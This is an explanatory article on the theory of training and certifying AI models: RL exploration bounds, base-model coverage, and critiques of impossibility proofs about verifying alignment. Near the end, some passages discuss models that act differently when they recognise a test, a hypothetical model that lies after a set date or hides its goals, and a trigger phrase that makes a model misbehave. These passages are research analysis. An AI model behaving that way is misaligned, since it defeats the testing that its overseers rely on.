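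| Bound based on | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error factor, PPO | Correct on whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the horizon | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Number of states, with systematic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Steps ahead whose rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
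| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

A constant prediction that PPO would succeed would have been right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound was barely informative, even with its most favourable cut-off. The state-counting bound was fairly close in size but ranked the problems poorly. It assumes an algorithm that deliberately seeks out unfamiliar states, whereas PPO and DQN mostly explore at random.

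The effective horizon came from an unexpected regularity in the data. In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent acts optimally if it always chooses the action that gives the highest average reward when followed by random actions until the episode ends. PPO solved 80 of these 104 problems but only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the regularity into a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each with random play to the end of the episode, repeats this m times and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A actions and a horizon of T, the algorithm uses T² · A^k · m steps in total. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. With that choice of k and m, the total is T² · A^(effective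 horizon) steps, while the worst-case number of steps grows as A^T.

For the hidden path, the effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon. A correct first action hardly changes the average reward, because random play almost never completes the rest of the path. If every correct action earns its own reward, the effective horizon is short and barely depends on the length of the episode. It stays short even if all those rewards arrive together at the end, because partly correct behaviour still earns more than entirely wrong behaviour.

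One of the Atari problems is the first 50 steps of *Freeway*, with three actions. The worst-case formula gives a bound of more than 10²⁵ training steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million training steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the effective-horizon bound was still more than a hundred times too high.

The effective horizon did less well at predicting how much extra intermediate rewards would speed up learning. Its predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while the bound based on steps ahead reached 0.70 for DQN. The other three bounds cannot predict any change, because they don't depend on the rewards. Calculating the effective horizon also requires the full table of states and transitions, which nobody has for a large task. The measure can therefore help explain results on problems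 that people can already list in full, but it does not forecast results on new ones.

In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to problems with randomness. They modified each BRIDGE problem so that the previous action had a 25% chance of being repeated at every step, and replaced the table of averages with a neural network fitted to random play. This method succeeded on 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and on none that both failed to solve. It failed on some problems that PPO or DQN solved, so random play with shallow lookahead does not fully explain their success.

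*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the pattern, arguing that deep reinforcement learning approximates a policy made by conditioning a model on success. In 140 small random problems, a structural flaw in such policies tended to be worse where the estimated effective horizon was longer. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) points out that measures based on a table of states leave out how hard it is for a network to learn useful features, and that the existing measures that go beyond tables are intractable for relevant environments. For example, researchers have made DQN learn from fewer samples by resetting its network to random weights, which leaves the table unchanged.

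### Coverage

The effective horizon can be calculated for any starting policy, not just random play. If a pretrained policy often continues well after a good first action, the learner can tell sooner that the action is good. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies on 82 of their problems and found that the effective horizon predicted how much this helped. Language models always start from a pretrained policy, so for them the question is how likely the base model already is to do what developers want.

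*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this with a coverage coefficient. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and outputs, of an output's probability under the ideal tuned model (the optimum of the RLHF objective) to its probability under the starting model. When tuning raises the probability of answering "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.649, the coefficient is about 3.2. If the starting probability were one in a billion and the ideal model nearly always gave the answer, the coefficient would be about a billion. It roughly equals the number of samples needed from the starting model before a good output appears by chance.

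Foster and colleagues proved that the coverage coefficient puts a lower limit on running time, which must be at least the number of samples an algorithm requests from the model. When the reward ranges up to 1 and there are enough features, any algorithm in their framework must either score at least an eighth of all possible outputs or draw a number of samples proportional to the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(1/(2b)), where b is the weight on the KL penalty. The bound includes exp(1/(2b)) because a heavy penalty keeps the ideal model close to the starting one, so the coefficient can't exceed exp(1/b).

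The proof again uses a problem with one good output, this time hidden among the possible responses to a single prompt. An algorithm can keep sampling from the starting model until it finds the good response. Or it can search for weights that make that response likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

This is a limit on computation. An earlier algorithm by Xie and colleagues needs fairly few scored responses however poor the coverage is, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that also needs fairly few scores, and its running time grows as a power of the coverage coefficient. It draws many responses from the starting model and, in its first phase, obtains scores only for pairs of responses whose features differ in a way it has not yet covered.

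Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for real models. It treats everything except the network's last layer as frozen, which at best approximates training all the weights. It also requires the algorithm to obtain every response it scores by sampling from a model, so it does not cover cases where a person writes the good response and gives it to the algorithm.

### When only a complete answer counts

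Coverage can be very low even for a model that predicts each token well. Suppose a reward requires one exact sequence of 200 tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 when the previous ones are right. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, so the model would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average to produce it once. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 13%, and the average falls to seven or eight attempts. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore make an impractical search easy. Most tasks accept many different answers, and coverage then depends on their combined probability.

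*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a model in which each prompt has one correct response, the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other, and training changes only the last layer. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update is the learning rate times the reward times the direction that makes the sampled response more likely, so an incorrect response produces no update.

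If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a variant of this method raises that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. γ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. This is encouraging for behaviour that the base model already shows one time in a hundred.

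The barrier appears when developers want a low error rate over all prompts. Suppose that on 5% of prompts the base model does no better than picking each token at random. Training may reach a 10% error rate with few reward queries, because it can ignore those prompts, but reaching 1% can require about k^N queries, where k is the vocabulary size and N the response length. With k = 32 and N = 128, that is more than 10¹⁹². Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no pretraining method avoids the barrier until it has enough labelled examples to make the model accurate without reinforcement learning.

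Both negative results show only that for every learner there is some combination of features and data on which it does this badly. Success on easy prompts might still improve performance on hard ones when the features are more helpful. In a synthetic experiment with those values of k and N, four of the 32 clusters of prompts had starting probabilities below 10⁻¹². Training with a reward for complete answers left all four probabilities near zero.

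Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open language model, with its post-trained version on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training improved results across most of the range of problems, but there were some that neither version ever answered correctly. They drew 64 answers per problem, and a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each answer would get all 64 wrong about 94% of the time. The experiment therefore can't distinguish problems that would take a thousand attempts from those that would take 10¹⁹².

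### Changing the starting probability

Clay and colleagues controlled the starting probability directly. They used reinforcement learning to train small open models to produce a particular film quotation, and rewarded an output only if it contained the whole quotation. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on examples containing the quotation before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 sampled outputs that contained the full quotation.

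| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Fine-tuned copy, before | Fine-tuned copy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

The model that started with about a 3.5% probability of producing the quotation learned it, but the one that started at about 0.5% did not learn it reliably. Clay and colleagues write that the second model "failed entirely", although their figures show it rising to 10%. The two models also differ in size, but size is not the main explanation. The copy of Qwen3-1.7B that started at 14% reached 98.7%, while the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest size tested, never produced the quotation.

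These results don't show a threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. Qwen2-7B's starting probability of 3.52% means one success in about 28 attempts, and Qwen3-1.7B's 0.48% means one in about 208. If the number of attempts needed is proportional to 1/α, Qwen3-1.7B needs roughly seven times as many, which more compute could supply. Qwen2-7B spent about 40 training steps on a plateau before it improved, so a comparable plateau for Qwen3-1.7B would last nearly 300 steps.

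A second task confirms that there is no universal cut-off. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 3.9% of the time, slightly above the rate from which Qwen2-7B learned its quotation. But when training rewarded only the correct final answer, the success rate stalled at about 10%.

### Why this limit fits better

The older lower bounds describe the hardest environment in a large family, and the games in BRIDGE are not that environment. The coverage bound contains a number specific to the model and task, which people can estimate by sampling. When developers set up a task with a single reward for a complete answer, it also closely resembles the theorists' worst case, the hidden path, because an answer with one mistake earns as little as nonsense.

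Part of the argument holds for any network, without assuming linear features. If a response has probability α and nothing else in training changes that probability, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − α)ⁿ. For the 200-token sequence, the chance of seeing no reward in a million attempts is 99.9%.

The condition that nothing else changes the probability is the weak point, because training on thousands of different prompts may teach a model skills that make a previously hopeless problem solvable. The quotation and AIME experiments each had one target, which left little opportunity for this, so their agreement with the theory is weaker evidence about training on a broad mixture of tasks. Researchers disagree about how much such training adds to a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models tuned by reinforcement learning outperformed their base models when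 allowed a few attempts per problem, but that the base models caught up when allowed many. This suggests that training mostly made existing successes more frequent. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite other work arguing that rewards for correct answers improve the base model's reasoning itself.

### Ways round the barrier

Denser rewards make partial progress visible. If a judge checks after each token whether the response is still correct, the 200-token sequence takes about 222 attempts at single tokens instead of 1.4 billion attempts at the whole. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that such feedback reduces the worst-case dependence on length from k^N to N·k. In their synthetic experiment, it also raised the average success rate on the four clusters where that rate had stayed near zero.

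Clay and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. Rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the quotation, letter by letter, brought its success rate to nearly 50%. On the AIME problem, partial credit for five steps of the solution raised the rate to 92%, but the judge needed the solution to award that credit. With the letter-by-letter reward, the fine-tuned copy produced the exact quotation less often than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses already earned a high reward. Even with partial credit, a model that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the correct AIME answer learned some of the intermediate steps but never gave the answer.

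Learning from demonstrations is often simpler than exploring. Du and colleagues point out that an algorithm that can watch an expert needs only a manageable number of examples in a setting where exploration would need exponentially many. The quotation experiment shows this in practice. Fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-8B on a few demonstrations made the behavior likely enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. Supervised fine-tuning ordinarily serves this purpose.

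Better exploration helps in a more limited way. Within the framework of Foster and colleagues, no way of choosing samples can make up for poor coverage when each attempt is a complete response. If the algorithm can instead return to a partly written response and try different continuations, coverage of each token matters rather than coverage of the whole response. Their proof of this assumes that a model writing one token at a time can represent the ideal policy.

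These escapes considerably reduce the range of alignment problems to which the barrier applies. People can write examples of a polite refusal or an honest admission of uncertainty, and base models probably already produce such text fairly often. The barrier is more serious for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate and whose partial successes nobody can recognise, such as a sound solution to a problem too hard for the model's supervisors.

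## Certifying that a model is aligned

Even when training succeeds, developers still have to verify that it did. Ideally, they could inspect or test the finished model and obtain a certificate, which guarantees that the model behaves as intended on every input it might receive. Several papers claim to prove that no procedure can provide one. Some proofs concern the limits of computation, because someone who can read every weight of a model may still be unable to work out what it will do. Others concern the limits of evidence, because a tester sees only a finite number of outputs.

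### Arbitrary programs

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose some program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When D reads its own text, it stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

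Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's outputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether that program has it. One such property is producing bomb-making instructions for at least one input.

The proof shows that a decider for the property would also solve the halting problem. A program that runs for ever on every input never produces bomb-making instructions, so it lacks the property. Let G be a program that does produce them. To find out whether some program T halts on an input I, write a new program M with two steps:

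1. Run T on I and discard the result.
2. Run G on M's own input.

If T halts, M reaches the second step and behaves exactly like G, so it has the property. If T runs forever, M never outputs anything and lacks the property. Anyone can write M without knowing whether T halts. A program that could always determine whether M has the property could therefore determine whether T halts on I, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other property of this kind, except that if the endless program has the property, G must be a program that lacks it.

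*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the same idea to harm. Its program HaltHarm runs a program T on an input I and then carries out an explicitly harmful action. If running T cannot hurt anyone, HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. So no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program, and conclude that no computable procedure can contain it.

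If containment means blocking all harmful runs and allowing all others, undecidability rules it out. A procedure can still allow only runs with a proof of harmlessness and block everything else, but it will block some harmless runs.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but think this will not help with superintelligence. They argue that superintelligent machines would be written in languages that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as input. But such a language can also express very simple programs, so using it doesn't make a particular program unpredictable. Perhaps any system simple enough to verify is too simple to help with epidemics or climate change, but the theorem does not prove this.

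They also give the example of Turing machines with only five states. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 of these machines never halt but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. No single procedure can determine whether any given Turing machine halts, but people could still find the answer for each machine in this finite set.

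### Programs built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that Rice's theorem applies to AI. They describe a model that defeats any verifier by running the verifier on the model's own code and doing the opposite of what is predicted. However, they emphasise that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and developers can choose which programs to build. If developers start with components that provably have a property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, every resulting system provably has it too.

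A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply a test to each output, so alignment, as defined by that test, is decidable. But this check is infeasible in practice, because there are more possible 20-token prompts than atoms in the observable universe.

Halting is not enough by itself. A program can take a number n, run T on I for n steps, and output something harmful if T has finished by then and something harmless otherwise. This program always halts, but it produces a harmful output for some n exactly when T halts on I. The guarantee in Melo and colleagues' example also depends on the fixed length of the input.

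Language models in use generally have both limits, since their context window is finite and developers cap the length of their outputs. Melo and colleagues point out that a program calling the model in an open-ended loop, as AI agents do, can lose the guarantee of halting, and that a counter that stops the loop restores it. They also propose giving the system a reward that falls with time, but this would make it halt only if it actually maximises the reward, whereas the counter works whatever the system's goals are.

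Melo and colleagues state that making alignment decidable does not make a model aligned. They suggest a simpler way to get a guarantee, which is to run the test on each output during use and replace any output that fails with a harmless default. Every released output then passes the test, and nobody has to analyse the network. But someone still has to write a program that recognises harmful outputs, including those whose harm depends on what a reader does with them.

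### How hard it is to check a network

Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision fall outside Rice's theorem. The limit that applies to these fixed-size networks comes from computational complexity, meaning how long the check takes.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is specified which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks a given linear rule. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a straightforward solver may have to go through them all. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presented a solver that delays choosing whether units are on or off. It could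 handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is an input that breaks the rule. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

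One way to prove the hardness is to turn logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has variables that can be true (1) or false (0), and conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". A ReLU unit that computes max(0, z − x − y) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such unit per condition and adds up their outputs. Inputs can also be fractions between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to detect them. The expression max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the second output is the sum of this expression over all the variables. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero, so a tool that could always quickly determine whether such an input exists could solve every such puzzle quickly.

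This is a worst-case result because these networks are built from puzzles rather than trained. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 such networks for finding bugs in verification tools.

Language models are transformers, for which the worst case can be far harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified type in which each position attends only to the single highest-scoring position, instead of blending information from many. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. This is a basic safety question if "accept" means "produce a forbidden output". In the worst case, the memory required to answer it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and under standard assumptions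 the time grows doubly exponentially.

The proof works because a small transformer can check a very long input. The input is a table, written out row by row, whose 2^N columns are labeled with N-bit binary numbers. Each position compares its entry with the one before it and, by attending to the most recent position with the same label, with the one directly above. These checks can confirm that the table correctly records a computation with exponentially many memory cells. Bergsträßer and colleagues chose a computation that counts through every number its memory can hold, so the shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only as a power of n. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

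A model with a context window of a million tokens can never receive such an input. Once input length is limited, a prompt that produces a forbidden output is a proof that one exists, and anyone can check it by running the model. This puts the question back in NP if the window counts as part of the problem's size. The question may still be hard, but not because of astronomically long inputs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that almost all formal reasoning problems are undecidable for transformers with both an encoder and a decoder, but undecidability also requires something unbounded, such as the length or precision of the computation.

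### What verifiers manage

Verification tools often do much better than the worst case. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 45 networks for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs. Checks on these networks took from seconds to days when researchers first ran them, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check. Ladner and colleagues also list an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The designers of another benchmark shrank its transformers to only two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these transformers classified small images with about 60% accuracy.

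Verifiers can fail to reach an answer even on networks trained to be easy to certify. Kaulen gave the leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on six such image classifiers. It left 2,994 checks undecided, about 5% overall and 14% for one classifier. Verifiers also make mistakes. In a competition between them, the organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place.

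Most of these checks concern narrow properties, such as whether any tiny change to a particular photograph can change its label. The benchmark closest to chatbots covers medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a small two-layer network that classifies those numbers. The guarantee covers a box around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence, but not the language model itself or rewordings that land outside the box.

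A verifier for a full-size language model would have to be much faster than these. It would also need a formal statement of the property to check, and nobody has written one for honesty. The NP-completeness theorem assumes such a statement is available, so it does not address this obstacle.

### Do safe networks have zero volume?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and presents "five pillars of impossibility". One is a claimed theorem that the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible settings, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. If the theorem were true, an ordinary random choice of weights would have zero probability of giving a robustly safe network.

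The proof assigns each network a safety margin and counts the network as safe if its margin is at least some number ε. It shows that a suitable change to the weights reduces the margin. If the margin is exactly ε, even a tiny change of this kind makes the network unsafe. If the margin is larger, Yao argues that one can still choose a change that takes it below ε, and concludes that every safe network has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it.

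That conclusion is wrong, because a network with a larger margin needs a larger step to become unsafe. The margin varies continuously with the weights, as stated in the proof. Suppose ε is 0.1, a network has a margin of 0.3, and moving the weights by a distance d changes the margin by at most 2d. Then every network within a distance of 0.1 is also safe. Those networks fill a ball with positive volume, so a single network with some margin to spare refutes the theorem.

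The proof would fail even if every safe network had unsafe neighbours, because safe networks could still make up almost all of the space. Similarly, every interval on the number line contains fractions, yet the numbers that are not fractions account for its entire length. Yao's experiment also conflicts with the claim that safe policies have measure zero. It counted a policy as safe if its hazard probability was below 1%, and 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) qualified. Yao presents this as support, but a set of measure zero would have produced none. Even a very small fraction would be little evidence about training, which does not pick weights at random. Training can produce networks that recognise cats, for example, although random weights almost never do.

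Yao also argues that verification is hard. The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that is safe on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. Checking whether the policy is always safe is then as hard as checking whether the formula is always true, another problem with no known fast method. This part of the argument is sound, and it extends to any tolerated error rate below 2^−m, because one bad input out of 2^m already exceeds that rate.

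The limit of 2^−m shrinks as m grows, so any fixed tolerance falls outside the hard region once a system is complex enough. Yao claims the reverse, that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the region for any sufficiently complex system. At that tolerance, the proof covers inputs of at most 29 bits, and a tester could try all 537 million of those. With longer inputs, a few billion random tests can distinguish a policy that never fails from one that fails on more than one in a billion inputs.

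Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some policy that none of them can align. A simple counterexample is to replace the policy with one that always gives a safe default answer. The replacement is useless but safe, and the proof assumes that such a policy exists.

The paper's best argument, which is not one of the pillars, is that capable systems may search for exactly the rare situations in which a safety rule fails, so an average error rate could be the wrong thing to measure. This is a good reason to worry about the worst case, but it does not fix the problem with the claim about volume.

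### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any fixed, consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of this theorem to argue that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through.

For any number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true for all but finitely many strings x, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Suppose a checker could confirm a proof of one such statement for a large n. A program could then search through all strings and proofs until the checker confirmed one, and output that x. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write when n is a million. For large enough n, the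 program would be shorter than n bits, so it would output a string that no program of its length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm any of these statements when n is large enough.

This is a valid theorem about how far a string can be compressed, but a guardrail can block a prompt without determining how far it can be compressed. A guardrail that rejects everything, for example, rejects the prompts in the proof. The search program also goes through the list of forbidden prompts, so the proof assumes some way of recognising them. In the version for finite context windows, Vassilev allows that the statement may be false for every forbidden prompt, and then counts the checker's failure to prove it as satisfying the theorem.

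Vassilev's practical argument is stronger. A request to show "how people break encryption systems used by banks" might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails in response, which is sensible even without the appeal to Gödel. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and colleagues, establishes a better-founded limit on filters. It shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some settings no efficient filter outside a model can reliably prevent harmful content.

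### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Agarwal illustrates the limits of evidence with a system that has a single parameter θ. It receives a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, that is, if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but a tester cannot tell them apart without querying a number between 0.04 and 0.06, because they give the same answer everywhere else.

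The general theorem assumes that for any finite set of queries, some aligned system and some misaligned system agree on all of them. A verifier that relies on those queries must treat the two alike, so it either certifies the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one. For the one-parameter system, Agarwal also shows that any n queries leave a gap of width at least 1/(n + 1). If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a verifier that never certifies a misaligned system must reject aligned ones across at least half the gap.

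This calculation assumes the boundary is set after the verifier has chosen its queries, but in the example the boundary is known to be 0.05. When queried at x = 0.05, the system outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this single query is enough to judge every system correctly except the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05.

Anyone who can read the parameter θ can settle the matter by comparing it with 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof lets the verifier use only the answers to queries. Finite evidence can establish facts about infinitely many inputs when it includes the system's inner workings. For example, knowing that a system computes 2x + 1 is enough to prove that its output never exceeds 3 on inputs between 0 and 1. Agarwal's introduction gives another example, a sorting algorithm that people can prove correct for every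 possible list.

Agarwal argues that the evidence barrier would remain even if NP problems had fast solutions. That is true for a verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A verifier that reads the weights could use the fast solution to check a linear rule over a whole region of inputs, without testing them one by one. A language model's weights are much harder to interpret than θ, because there are billions of them and nobody knows which settings correspond to honesty. But that difficulty comes from limits on computation and understanding, not from the finite number of tests.

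### The trilemma

Agarwal combines the two barriers into a trilemma. No verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows at most as a power of the system's size. A verifier can have any two of these properties. An exact solver is sound and complete but may take exponential time. A procedure that certifies all systems is complete and tractable but not sound.

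Fast and sound methods give up completeness, often by keeping only rough information about the network. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that tracks the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. In an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, Agarwal found that interval bound propagation could certify a safety rule on up to 49% of the intended region and was inconclusive on the larger regions tested.

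Agarwal treats this as confirmation of the trilemma. However, 32 ReLU units in one layer divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. An exact solver could check every piece almost immediately and either prove the rule or find an input that breaks it. The experiment therefore shows how loose one method is on a network that is easy to verify exactly.

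Completeness is also the requirement that developers can most easily do without. They need only one useful model that a sound procedure will certify, and if the procedure rejects other aligned models, that wastes money but does no harm. The trilemma leaves open whether anyone can build a language model that a sound and fast verifier would accept.

### Random tests

With random queries, nobody can arrange for every query to miss an interval chosen in advance. In the one-parameter example, 300 uniformly random queries would all miss the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 only about 0.2% of the time. A tester who doesn't know θ can estimate it from the share of zeros among the outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, 15,000 random queries are enough to keep the chance of accepting a system with θ = 0.06, or of rejecting one with θ = 0.04, at or below 5%. Agarwal allows for this kind of statistical assurance,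 which is not strictly sound because it has a small, known probability of error.

Suppose a model fails on a small fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

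| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures that rate would give in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The formula makes no assumption about the network, so it applies to models of any size. It does assume that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only half, the bound doubles. It also assumes a single model and a single round of tests. Developers who keep changing a model until it passes will eventually pass by luck. If 20 models each have a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average.

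Most importantly, the test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. If no input is more than 100 times as common in use as in testing, the bound grows by at most a factor of 100, so a million clean tests still limit the failure rate to 3 in 10,000. Without a limit on distribution shift, the tests don't bound the failure rate in use. Suppose a phrase always makes a model misbehave and appears in one in a trillion test prompts. A million tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time.

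A model that can recognise a test creates a similar problem. Großmann cites experiments in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. If models behave better on prompts that look like tests, passing any number of such prompts does not bound the failure rate on other prompts.

### Functions that fit the same data

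The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of testing can show what a language model has learned. In his example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. All data from before that moment fit both functions equally well, along with infinitely many others. That date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. Arvan concludes that researchers can never know whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves.

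Arvan is right that finite test results fit many hypotheses about what a model will do later, but the same is true of evidence about anything. Every observation of gravity also fits a law under which gravity stops next January. People still trust bridges, because they judge some hypotheses more plausible than others that fit the same data. Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through policing and social incentives. But evidence that incentives work is also finite, and fits the hypothesis that they will stop working on a certain date. If the argument ruled out knowledge from testing, it would also rule out knowing that this remedy works.

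The usual reply appeals to inductive bias: training has no evident reason to produce a network that stores an arbitrary date and changes its behaviour then. Any such network would also need different weights from an honest one, since identical weights compute identical functions. So the two hypotheses fit the same behaviour but not the same complete description of the model, and what prevents people from telling them apart is the difficulty of reading the weights. (If the weights later change, a certificate for the old ones no longer applies.)

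This reply works well against arbitrary dates but less well against a model that behaves honestly only when it expects people to check, because that is a general strategy and may not be much more complicated than honesty. Arvan also raises this possibility, arguing that models learn to recognise tests and hide their goals. Whether training tends to produce such a model is an empirical question about inductive bias. The existence of infinitely many other functions doesn't answer it, and neither does the current theory of deep learning.

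## Behaviours that training makes rare but does not remove

RLHF can't completely remove an unwanted behaviour, even in theory. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by an exponential factor that is never zero when the reward is finite, so anything the starting model could produce remains possible. Models therefore need much more checking than they would if training could delete the behaviour. How much this matters in practice depends on how small the remaining probability is and whether someone can raise it again through a suitable prompt, further training or control over how the answer begins.

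### Support preservation

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls an alignment method support-preserving if every output that was possible before alignment stays possible afterwards. The definition covers RLHF, direct preference optimisation and similar methods, provided they never cut a probability to exactly zero.

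Their first theorem is that if harmful outputs have a positive total probability before such a method is applied, they still have one afterwards. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the method multiplies the probability of each harmful output by a positive factor. The theorem puts no lower limit on the new probability, since the factors can be arbitrarily small. The floor p(y) · exp(−R/b) is more informative because it limits how small the factor can be.

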